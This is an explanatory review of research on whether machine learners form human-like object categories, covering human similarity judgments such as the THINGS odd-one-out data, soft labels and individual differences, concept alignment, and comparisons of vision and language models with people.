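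But a learner can't predict everything, and what it needs to predict depends on its aims. The critique illustrates this with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. Two learners see the whole grid, and both must use short programs to decide which squares to flip. One earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making a white rim around a black centre. The first would probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "centre", although they differ only in their aims. The critique concludes that when learners agree, it is almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits and aims.

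The defender replies that the hypothesis is about learners with general abilities, which a narrow game can't produce. Such learners don't need the same senses. People can't see radio waves, but they formed a concept of them once they knew enough physics. But the defender also thinks a fully general learner must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. Unless someone can measure generality in another way, any learner that fails to find these abstractions will count as not general enough, and the hypothesis can't be refuted.

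Another commenter proposes putting both learners on the same board. Each would then have to predict the other's moves, so the first would need the concepts of rim and centre too. This reply is better for anyone building machines to work among people, because such a machine has to predict what people will do. People sort things into cups and bowls, so the machine has reason to learn those categories, whatever caused them. However, it might use "cup" only to predict people, and use other categories to plan its own actions.

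People also dispute whether similarity exists independently of the observer. A commenter on the 2026 essay points out that colours can form a tight cluster on one standard colour scale but not on another. The other side answers that work on natural abstractions uses information theory, which doesn't depend on the choice of scale. This answer works if two learners measure the same things in different units, but not if one of them lacks a measurement altogether, as a black-and-white camera does for blue.

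Differences in size between learners raise a similar problem. An ant can walk up the outside of a mug and down the inside, but it has little use for the mug as something people drink from. This is a good objection to the claim that nearly all learners share our categories. It matters less for engineers, whose machines will mostly learn from photographs and text that people produced at human scale.

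### Which cause explains which categories

Structure in the world best explains why people pick out whole solid objects. The parts of a solid thing move together, so any learner that has to predict where things will go has a reason to treat them as one object, as infants do by four months. A learner that sees only still photographs has less evidence about which parts belong together, because it never sees them move.

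The same cause probably explains why people agree about kinds of living things, such as robins and oaks. American students who didn't know the names of South American birds sorted them much as ornithologists do, and blind people can work out a good deal about an animal's shape from its kind. Shared needs may explain why people and monkeys give so much weight to animals and faces.

Human bodies and the structure of the objects themselves both help explain why people agree about cups and chairs. Cups are sized to fit human hands and mouths. But now that people have made millions of them, their properties go together much as a bird's do, so a machine could learn to pick out typical cups without having hands or sharing the needs that led people to make them. Erik and colleagues make a similar point about cars, which they consider probably as natural an abstraction as trees.

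Language and culture best explain where people put boundaries in a continuous range, such as the one from cups to bowls or from green to blue. A machine will share those boundaries only if it learns from speakers of a particular language. However, speakers of 110 languages chose similar best examples of colours, so that agreement probably has a different cause. A likely one is that people have similar eyes, and a machine whose camera recorded different wavelengths from the human eye might choose other examples.

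## What a learner could take as the human target

An engineer who wants a learner to sort vessels as people do has to decide whose answers to use and what to do when they conflict. The learner could match the average of many people's judgments, the whole distribution of their answers, one particular person's answers, or only the coarse structure on which nearly everyone agrees.

| Target | Data it needs | What it loses | When it suits |
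|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A few answers per question, pooled from many people | Opposite views, which cancel out | People differ only by random noise |
| Distribution of answers | Dozens of people answering each question | Which answers come from the same person | The learner has to predict what a stranger will say |
| One person's concepts | Many answers from that person, or a few plus a model of how people vary | What everybody else thinks | The learner works for one person |
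| Coarse structure | Enough people per item to establish near-unanimity | Fine distinctions and borderline cases | Mistakes are costly and the learner can hold back |

### Averages that describe nobody

Suppose people rate how different two animals are, from 1 (very alike) to 9 (very different). Half of them think of penguins as birds, so they rate penguin and chicken at 1 and penguin and seal at 9. The other half think of penguins as swimmers and give the opposite ratings. The mean is 5 for both pairs. A learner trained on the means would treat penguins as moderately different from both animals, although no one rated either pair that way.

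Averaging can also produce the wrong order. If everyone also rates penguin and salmon at 6, then each person places salmon between chicken and seal, but in the averages salmon is the least penguin-like of the three.

Averaging works well when people hold the same opinion and differ only by noise. If each rating is typically off by 2 points, the mean of 16 independent ratings is typically off by only half a point. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* uses such a table, averaged from 16 people's judgments of 92 images of humans, animals, and natural and artificial objects. The table has four main clusters, which probably survived averaging because most people make such broad divisions, but it doesn't show whether the 16 people agreed on finer distinctions.

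People's opinions are sometimes opposed, as in the penguin example. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. When people rated artworks, their preferences ranged continuously from figurative to abstract, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population, so the average mispredicted which kind of art they preferred. Far fewer people leaned the opposite way when a different group rated the same artworks, so an engineer can't tell from the objects alone whether an average will be safe to use. These were judgments of taste, and people probably oppose each other less often when they categorize everyday objects such as cups.

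### Odd-one-out judgments of 1,854 objects

The best-known pooled data on everyday objects come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) used an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. People don't have to name a feature or use a rating scale. The objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the researchers sampled 0.14% of them and collected 1.46 million judgments from about 5,000 people online.

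They then looked for a short description of each object that would predict these choices. Their program gives every object a list of 90 numbers, none of them negative. To find how similar two objects are, it multiplies their lists position by position and adds up the products. The more similar two objects in a triplet are, the more likely the third is to be the odd one out:

probability that C is the odd one out = exp(similarity of A and B) / (sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs)

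For example, if each list had only two numbers, one for drinking and one for metal, an enamel mug might be (2, 0.5), a glass (1.5, 0) and a hammer (0, 2). The similarity would be 3 for mug and glass, 1 for mug and hammer, and 0 for glass and hammer. The formula would give the hammer an 84% chance of being the odd one out, the glass 11% and the mug 4%.

Training adjusts the numbers to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty that pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The researchers then removed the dimensions with low values, which left 49. Other people could easily label most of these, for example as "food-related" or "red". Riesenhuber (2020) notes in a commentary, *How the mind sees the world*, that six to eleven dimensions per object are enough to achieve 95% to 99% of the model's performance.

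The model correctly predicted 64.6% of the choices it had not seen, compared with 33.3% for guessing and a noise ceiling of 68.9% set by disagreement between people. This is about 88% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The model also came close to the ceiling when new participants judged a set of 48 objects in every possible combination.

Riesenhuber takes the study to show that "people share a mental representation of objects". The scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the ceiling is low where people disagree, and a model can reach it without matching anyone. Given chicken, penguin and seal, half the people in the earlier example would always pick the seal and half the chicken. The ceiling would be 50%, and a model that always picked the seal would reach it while always disagreeing with half the population.

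By 2023 the dataset had grown to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023, *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*). The same method now produced 66 dimensions, close to the number the researchers had predicted from the smaller dataset, but accuracy stayed at about 64%. The extra data mainly improved predictions about similar objects within a category.

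The researchers also gave some people the same triplets twice and found a within-person noise ceiling of 86.3%, more than 17 points above the ceiling between people. The within-person figure is an upper limit, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their answer. Even so, Hebart and colleagues conclude that models of individual participants could capture a lot of additional variation. Much of the apparent noise in the pooled data may come from people who consistently disagree with each other.

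Later methods extract the dimensions more carefully. VICE, which Hebart and Pereira (2022) helped to develop, estimates how uncertain each number is and gives a bound for calculating how much data an experiment needs. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that recovers dimensions from any table of similarities, even one with most entries missing. In the paper's simulations, the recovered dimensions were less accurate when the true dimensions overlapped more. When either method is applied to answers pooled across people, its results still describe only the group.

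### Soft labels

Suppose 60 of 100 people call a wide mug a cup and 40 call it a bowl. An ordinary training label would be "cup", while a soft label would record 60% "cup" and 40% "bowl".

One can score a learner against a soft label by penalizing it for surprise. For each answer a person gives, the penalty in bits is −log₂ of the probability the learner had assigned to that answer.

| Learner's prediction (cup/bowl) | Cost of each "cup" | Cost of each "bowl" | Average cost over the 100 people |
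|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6/0.4 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99/0.01 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 2.67 |

The overconfident learner does far worse than an uninformed one. Yet if each learner had to give one answer, the first and the last would both output "cup" and match 60% of people, the most any single answer can match. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a learner that represents people's disagreement from one that doesn't.

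Soft labels need many answers about each object. With 100 people, a measured share of 60% could be off by about 10 points. With ten people, it could be off by about 30 points, which is too much to tell whether most people would say "cup" or "bowl".

An early test was *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Its dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains about 50 people's labels for each of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck. The researchers took image-recognition networks already trained on ordinary labels and trained them further on these human answers. Some networks got a soft label for each photograph, which gives the share of people who chose each category. Others got one soft label for a whole category, which could convey that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs but not which cats they mistake. A third version used single labels drawn at random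 in proportion to people's answers. Training on human soft labels helped networks classify unfamiliar kinds of image and made them harder to fool with deliberately altered ones.

The photographs in CIFAR-10H are only 32 pixels wide, so people often disagreed because they couldn't see the animal clearly, and would presumably agree if they could. People disagree about how to categorize a wide mug even when they can see it clearly, and CIFAR-10H contains little disagreement of that kind.

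A soft label also doesn't show whether people are unsure or firmly divided. A 60/40 split could come from 60 people who are certain it's a cup and 40 who are certain it's a bowl, or from 100 people who are all unsure. In 2022, Katherine Collins, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller distinguished these cases by asking each person for probabilities instead of a single label. Networks trained on these probabilities did about as well as networks trained on single labels, with far fewer people per image, although each answer took longer to collect. Other researchers have trained networks on similarity judgments from the THINGS data instead of labels.

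Even perfect soft labels don't show which answers come from the same person. Suppose half of the population always groups animals by ancestry and half always by habitat, so that every question splits people 50/50. A learner that drew each answer separately from the soft labels would match this split on every question. But over ten questions, it would stick to one principle only about once in 512 attempts, while each person would always do so.

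### One person's concepts

The 1,854 objects in THINGS form about a billion triplets, too many for one person to judge. The average participant in the larger THINGS dataset made about 380 judgments, while the fitted model contains some 122,000 numbers (66 per object). Any estimate of one person's similarity structure at that scale therefore has to take most of its detail from other people's judgments.

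One solution is to use fewer objects. Colón, Peplinski and Rogers (2024) used computer-generated faces, places and objects that varied in five known ways, and fitted a separate five-dimensional description for each of 118 people. They wanted to find groups of people with similar representations without deciding beforehand who belonged together.

Another solution is to assume that everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different weights. Someone who thinks of penguins as birds would give ancestry a large weight and swimming a small one. An engineer would then have to estimate 66 weights per person instead of 122,000 numbers. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* proposes a similar framework for the odd-one-out task, in which everyone shares one set of features but people can still differ.

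Higashi tested whether giving each person different weights on the dimensions is enough to predict their judgments. For most of the face datasets it was, since predictions hardly improved when the model also allowed a person to reverse a dimension or have quirks about particular faces. For artworks, the model had to allow reversals. Estimating the weights took as few as 10 to 20 judgments, but the benefit was modest. In a task where people arranged faces by similarity, the correlation between predicted and actual distances rose from 0.295 for the population's average to 0.338 for the personal model.

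*Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* (2026) used an odd-one-out task with everyday objects and 779 people in the United States. Allowing for individual differences improved predictions of people's choices, and the researchers could measure the differences reliably and relate them to age and gender in a sample of 199. These results make it less likely that the gap between the two THINGS ceilings is only an effect of memory.

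A personal target is the obvious choice for a household robot that has to fetch "my cup", but a small amount of personal data may add little to what the robot has already learned about people in general. In the study by Durstewitz and Buehler, people's own definitions predicted their choices only slightly better than another person's definitions did. A personal target also includes one person's mistakes and changes of mind, and it is a poor basis for anything that affects other people.

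### Keeping only what nearly everyone agrees on

Human raters have sorted many of the THINGS objects into 27 broad categories. According to *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025), these cover 1,283 of the 1,854 objects, leaving nearly a third uncategorized. Identifying one of 1,854 equally likely objects takes 10.9 bits of information, and knowing its category provides at most 4.8 of them. A learner could therefore match every broad category and still fail to distinguish a mug from a bucket.

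People may agree at this level even though definitions of broad words such as "plant" differed most in Durstewitz and Buehler's study. Two people can both count a tulip as a plant while describing plants very differently. A coarse target should therefore record which things people group together, rather than what they say the broad words mean.

A target can also be coarse without using broad categories. It could include "cup" but label only the clear cases, so that an ordinary mug is a cup, a bucket isn't, and the wide mug is left unlabeled. Identifying the clear cases requires asking many people about each object. If all 20 people asked call something a cup, as many as 14% of the population could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. It takes about 60 unanimous answers to bring that figure down to 5%.

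### What else is in view

People's judgments of similarity also depend on which other objects they see. A mug and a glass seem alike next to a hammer, but the mug is the odd one out next to two glasses. The THINGS researchers address this by showing each pair of objects with many different third objects. The resulting measure of similarity doesn't depend on any one context, though people always make their judgments in some context.

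In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) give an example with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that ignores context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a picture of a deer, people pick the canoe, because the other two contain animals. Adding context to the models improved their predictions of human choices by up to 15%.

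That figure probably overstates how much context affects ordinary similarity judgments. In the original experiment, people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like the central one. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets by combining the two chosen pictures with each of the six rejected ones, treating the rejected picture as the odd one out. The people who chose the dog and the cart as most like the deer never had to judge how alike the dog and the cart are. The central picture was part of the question, so a model that wasn't given it was at a large disadvantage.

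Instructions can change the question more explicitly. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged the same 190 objects by appearance, by attributes such as function, or by where one would find them. A corkscrew is the odd one out by appearance when grouped with a wine glass and a test tube, but the test tube is the odd one out by location. Neither study compares the same people in two contexts. But William Labov's participants changed what they called a vessel when they imagined different contents, so part of the effect must occur within individuals. The data should therefore include what people were comparing and why, whichever of the four targets an engineer chooses.

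### Similar enough for what?

The choice of target depends on what the learner has to do. The least demanding standard is predicting labels. Borderline vessels are probably as rare in photographs as in conversation, so a learner could mislabel every one and still get nearly all vessels right. Soft labels suit this standard best because the learner can also learn from them when to be unsure.

Being understood is a different standard, because a listener can use the situation to work out what a speaker means, or ask. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) point out that two people can talk about apples without trouble even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. They propose that people and AI systems should be able to communicate as well as people do with each other. For that, it is probably enough, at least for objects, that both have similar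 typical examples of a category and some ability to notice misunderstandings.

The most demanding use of a human target is to specify a goal that a system will pursue hard. For example, a machine might have to design the cheapest possible cup and be able to predict perfectly whether most people would call something a cup. Depth, a stable base and walls that hold hot liquid all cost money, so the machine would remove as much of each as it could, stopping when only just over half of people still called the result a cup. Ordinary mugs would hardly affect the outcome, because they are well inside the category and the machine could still make them cheaper.

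If the machine's category contains errors, a search for the best design will tend to find them. Suppose the machine classifies 10,000 designs as cups, and people would reject 100 of them. A machine that picked one of the 10,000 at random would be wrong 1% of the time. But if every real cup costs at least 50 pence to make and even one of the rejected designs costs less, a machine that picks the cheapest design will always pick one that people would reject.

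Borderline cases matter most for this standard, but people agree least about them and have the least practice correcting each other on them. An engineer could restrict the machine to designs that 95% of people would call cups, which combines soft labels with the coarse target. This helps, but people have only judged objects that already exist. A machine that searches widely enough will reach designs that nobody has judged, and its estimate of how many people would call them cups will be a guess.

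### Concepts before values

Rane and colleagues argue that engineers have to align a machine's concepts with people's before they can align its values. In one example, a young child and an adult are dividing juice. The child believes a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and the adult could both want a fair division and still be unable to agree on one.

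Their AI examples have the same form. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It could have passed a test of label prediction if the test photographs also had snow. A self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian because, on their account, it had no concept of someone crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Instructing the car to protect pedestrians would not have helped, because it did not classify her as one.

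The argument is convincing for objects and people, since a rule about pedestrians can't work if the machine applies it to the wrong things. It is less convincing for concepts such as harm, because two people who disagree about whether an insult is harmful may already be disagreeing about values. It may be impossible to settle such concepts before settling values.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, looked for evidence in a simulation. They gave each of 100 imaginary actions a random morality score between −3 and 3. A learning program repeatedly chose from ten of these actions and received a reward that depended on the score. It also got a table of the similarity between each pair of actions, calculated as 6 minus the difference between their scores. The researchers then corrupted the table by replacing up to 80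 of the scores used to calculate it with random ones.

Over 4,500 runs with each of two kinds of program, less accurate tables were associated with lower rewards, slower learning and more immoral actions, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.7 in magnitude. Even a table that correlated at only about 0.35 with the true one was noticeably better than no table.

Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that human-like representations are necessary for learning human values, but they built the table from the morality scores themselves. An accurate table already encoded which actions were morally alike, so it's hardly surprising that a program with one learned faster which actions were good. The simulation doesn't show whether a human-like concept of a cup or a pedestrian would help a machine behave well. Each run also continued until the program had chosen the best actions several times in a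 row, so the result is mostly about how quickly a program learns and how much harm it does while learning.

### Settling meanings in conversation

The alternative is to let people and machines work out what they mean as they go. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) describe a client who asks a designer to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The designer adds bright colours and cartoons, but the client had imagined bold shapes and less text. Both readings are reasonable, and a survey of what people find appealing to five-year-olds could not have shown the designer which one this client had in mind.

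On their account, a person interprets a request by building a temporary frame for the task. The frame includes the features that seem relevant (such as colour and amount of text), the preferred value of each, how the features constrain one another and which matter most. Two people are misaligned if their frames differ in ways that matter for the task. They can then address the difference directly. For example, the client might say that "playful" doesn't mean busy, or suggest thinking of a children's museum instead of a birthday party. An AI system could make this possible by showing its interpretation before or alongside the poster, so that the client can correct the interpretation instead of guessing at new prompts.

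This avoids choosing among the four targets in advance, and the result only has to be good enough for the job. It also fits Kabbach and Herbelot's view that people coordinate their use of words without sharing concepts. Rane and colleagues agree that people adjust their concepts through interaction, and they want machines to do so too. The two groups disagree mostly about how much has to be in place beforehand. A designer who asks whether the problem is the pictures or the amount of text relies on the client to divide the poster into pictures and text in the same way. Repair therefore seems to need at least the coarse target as a starting point.

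Somebody also has to notice a misunderstanding before it can be repaired. Marti and colleagues found that people expect most others to agree with them even when hardly anyone does, so a client may never think to ask how the machine interprets a word. Displaying the interpretation would help, provided that the machine acts on it. Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the displayed frame reflects the system's internal state. This hardly matters for a poster, because the client can look at the result. But a system that makes thousands of decisions a day could display an acceptable definition of a cup while producing objects that people wouldn't drink from, and its owner might check only a few of them.

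## How close trained models come to human categories

A trained model could match human categories because it learned them while training on another task, such as predicting text, or because engineers trained it on people's similarity judgments. A match without such judgments would support the premise that the causes of human agreement also act on machines. If models don't learn human categories that way, engineers can still train them on the judgments.

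### Odd-one-out answers from language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had answered for the THINGS data. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 got photographs of the objects. ChatGPT-3.5 couldn't process pictures, so it got each object's name and a short definition. The researchers then looked for a short list of numbers, or dimensions, for each object that would predict each model's answers, as Hebart and colleagues had done for people. They kept 66 dimensions per model to match the number used for people.

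| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the 66 dimensions predict that group's own choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those choices | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects sorted into the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |

The top row measures how well 66 numbers per object summarise a model's own answers, not how well those answers agree with people's. Gemini could have scored 63.4% even if its answers had differed from people's on every question. The models' ceilings come from asking them the same questions at least 14 times. ChatGPT-3.5's answers to a repeated question apparently differed about as often as different people's answers do, whereas a single person who sees a question twice is much more consistent.

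The other two rows do compare the models with people. To get the category scores, the researchers averaged the positions of each category's members and assigned every object to the category with the nearest average. Chance accuracy would be about 10%. Both models did nearly as well as the human data. ChatGPT-3.5 had an advantage, though, because it read dictionary definitions, which usually include the kind of thing an object is, such as "drinking vessel" for a mug.

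People and both models shared many dimensions, such as those for animals, food and vehicles. But people had dimensions for white, red and black, which both models lacked. The models had narrower dimensions, such as those for headwear and livestock. Gemini merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects.

Du and colleagues also compared similarity tables for 48 objects, using some smaller models whose internal states they could read. Qwen2-VL, which accepts pictures, correlated with people at 0.70 when its table was built from its odd-one-out answers, but at only 0.42 when the table was built from the numbers inside its image-processing part. The two tables correlated with each other at 0.38. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the correlations with people were 0.51 using its answers and 0.49 using its internal state. So an engineer who inspects a model's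 internal state may find something much less human-like than its answers. The more human-like structure could still be in a later part of Qwen2-VL, since the researchers took only the output of its visual part.

The models' dimensions matched brain data fairly closely. Du and colleagues used fMRI scans of people looking at natural scenes, and compared similarity tables from small patches of the brain with tables from the models' dimensions. ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions matched the brain data about 60% as well as the dimensions from human judgments did, and Gemini's about 85% as well. The match was strong in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. However, the pictures used in the scans were different from those in THINGS, so the researchers had to train separate programs to estimate each dimension for the new pictures, and those programs may have contributed some of the match.

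Text alone seems to teach models some parts of human concepts much better than others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models with people's ratings of about 4,442 words and found that text-only models lacked the features that depend on the senses and movement. A preprint on the same number of words, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-4 came closer to people than GPT-3.5 did, and linked the improvement to GPT-4's additional training on images. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that representations learned from text prediction effectively predict human judgments. This could be true even if text-only models lack sensory features, because people born blind also give similarity judgments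 close to sighted people's while putting less weight on colour.

### The same choice for different reasons

A high correlation between two similarity tables doesn't show why they match. In their 2026 paper on recovering dimensions, Mahner and colleagues give the example of a dog being more similar to a cow than to a car, which could be because dogs and cows are both alive, both natural, or similar in shape.

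Several of the same researchers had already looked for the reasons in image-recognition networks. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 labelled classes. For each of 20 million triplets, they found the two pictures that produced the most similar internal states in the network and counted the third as its odd one out. They then extracted 70 dimensions from the network's choices and 68 from people's.

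The two similarity tables correlated at 0.55. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, or mixed appearance with meaning. The raters who classified the dimensions didn't know which ones came from people. Four other networks had the same visual bias, although it was weaker in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions.

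Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. The network had an "animal" dimension that correlated well with the human one, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high, presumably because animals in photographs are often behind wire. A network like this would do well on a test with ordinary pictures of animals but put an empty cage in the wrong group. Mahner and colleagues also found that people and the network often made the same choice based on quite different dimensions, so counting matching choices overstates how alike they are.

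### Rocks and materials

Newer models that handle both pictures and text match human judgments of appearance more closely. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, had such models rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map in which similar rocks are close together, then rotated and stretched the map to fit a human one as well as possible.

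After this adjustment, the dimensions of GPT-4o's map correlated with the human ones at 0.75 on average. The correlation was 0.93 for lightness but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. Allowing GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight raised the red-green correlation to 0.80, so the model did have the colour information but spread it over more dimensions. A larger map is also easier to fit to a smaller one, which may explain part of the rise.

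The researchers then tested whether the maps could predict how people classify rocks. They used an old theory of categorisation, in which a person compares a new object with remembered examples of each category. Similarity falls exponentially with distance on the map. Suppose someone remembers one granite and one basalt, and a new rock is at distance 1 from the granite and 2 from the basalt. The similarities are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻² ≈ 0.14, so the person should call the new rock granite about 73% of the time.

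After people learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types, maps built from GPT-4o's and Llama 4's similarity ratings predicted their answers better than a map built from human ratings. The human map was noisy because most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, while the models rated every pair. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models captured a less noisy version of what people see, so the result doesn't mean that the models represent rocks in a more human way than people do. The result also concerns perception rather than shared categories, because the participants had to learn the rock types from examples.

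GPT-4o did much worse in a comparison of materials. According to the conference abstract *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, its odd-one-out choices matched people's on 47% of triplets, compared with 33% for guessing. The abstract doesn't report how often two people agree on these triplets, so it is unclear how far GPT-4o was from human-level agreement.

### Do models converge with each other?

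If the world favours certain categories, different models should represent it more similarly as they improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, their measures of the distances between things become more alike. They conjecture that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

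The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares a vision model with a language model and needs only pictures with captions. The vision model processes each picture, and the language model processes its caption. For each item, the researcher finds the k closest items in each model and calculates the share that both models have in common. The score is the average of these shares. For example, suppose k = 2 and the vision model puts a mug closest to a glass and a bowl, while the language model puts it closest to a glass and a coffee pot. The models have one of the two items in common, so the mug's share is 1/2.

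Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items, or about 0.01 with 1,024 captioned pictures and k = 10. The best pairs of vision and language models in the 2024 paper scored around 0.16, which is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can look more alike than they are. One is width, the number of values in a representation. With many values and few samples, some will line up by chance, which inflates measures that compare whole similarity structures. The other is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 24 layers each give 576, so deeper models are more likely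 to have a close match by chance.

To correct for this, they use a version of the shuffling test in which they randomly reassign captions to pictures. If the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, they also take the best over all pairs in every shuffle. They count any score below the chance threshold as zero.

After this correction, most of the convergence in whole similarity structures disappeared. What remained was agreement about nearest neighbours, without agreement about the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which things are near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models and likewise found that agreement weakened as the test required closer matches in distance.

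This loss matters for human categories because a learner needs something like the distance between objects to decide whether a bowl counts as a cup. Two models can both place a glass and a bowl nearest to a mug but differ in how near they place the bowl. Agreement about neighbours could therefore support shared typical examples, but not shared boundaries.

More recent tests disagree about whether the trend will continue. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that more capable language models still align better with vision models, including newer ones, as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same type. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no amount of scaling will close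 this gap, because it comes from the data. One plausible reason is that a caption such as "a mug on a table" leaves out nearly everything a photograph contains. They also found that combined models fail less often when their vision and language parts are better aligned.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show that they had found the structure of reality, since they might share the same spurious correlations. It also wouldn't show that they agree with people. However, *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that fit human judgments. Other distinctions seem harder to align. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) contrasts recognising that a picture contains a dog with telling whether the dog is chasing a red ball or a blue one, and argues that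 overall scores don't reveal where alignment fails.

### Human categories in the training data

Almost all of these models learned from data that already reflected human categories. A language model learns from text in which people call some things cups and others bowls. CLIP learns from captions that people wrote. VGG-16 learned from English labels, so we should expect it to separate dogs from cats. Agreement between such a model and people is good evidence that a machine can learn human categories from human data, but weak evidence that it would develop them without that data.

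The best evidence of how closely trained models match human categories comes from vision models that learn without labels or captions. DINOv2, for example, learns partly by matching its representations of different crops of the same picture. People still chose and framed the photographs, usually with a whole object near the middle, but they didn't identify the objects for the model.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a new set of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, DINOv2 matched people's majority choice 57% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary classifier trained on labels, barely better than guessing. But on triplets that tested the boundary between two classes, the classifiers and the models trained to match pictures with captions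 did best and came close to the agreement between people, while a model trained to write captions did worse, at 70%.

DINOv2 also learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. The result is still consistent with the evidence about languages. Much of the broad similarity between objects seems to be learnable from pictures alone, while category boundaries seem to depend more on labels. Training on labels also doesn't push a classifier to place dogs closer to fish than to sofas, because it rewards distinguishing a dog from either one equally.

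### Training models on human judgments

Muttenthaler and colleagues developed AligNet, published in *Nature* in November 2025, to correct this by training models on human similarity judgments. According to Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, the THINGS dataset has too few pictures to train on directly, and powerful models overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills.

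The researchers got around this in three steps:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, and left it unchanged. They trained only a small adapter that rearranges its representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS, including how divided people were. A penalty discouraged large changes, to preserve what the model already knew about similar objects. This became the teacher.
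2. They ran the teacher on about a million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and grouped them into clusters. From these they built millions of triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet, the teacher estimated the probability that people would consider each pair the most similar.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, again with a penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

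One of Lampinen and Greff's examples uses pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but many vision models pick the cat because of superficial features such as the background colour. Suppose the teacher assigns 80% probability to fox and cat being the most similar pair and 10% to each of the other pairs, while a student assigns 30% to fox and cat, 60% to fox and starfish, and 10% to cat and starfish. The student's penalty is the average of log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability), weighted by the teacher's probabilities, which is 0.87 bits. The penalty is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

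The teacher predicted 61.7% of people's choices on test data from THINGS, about 85% of the way from guessing to the noise ceiling of 66.7%. All the students improved on the same test, with relative gains of 21% to 74%. The new judgments, called Levels, show where the students improved most.

| Kind of triplet | Before training | After training | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1% to 57.4% | 65.7% to 68.6% | 61.9% |
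| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0% to 62.9% | 58.9% to 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary between classes | 70.4% to 93.7% | Up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

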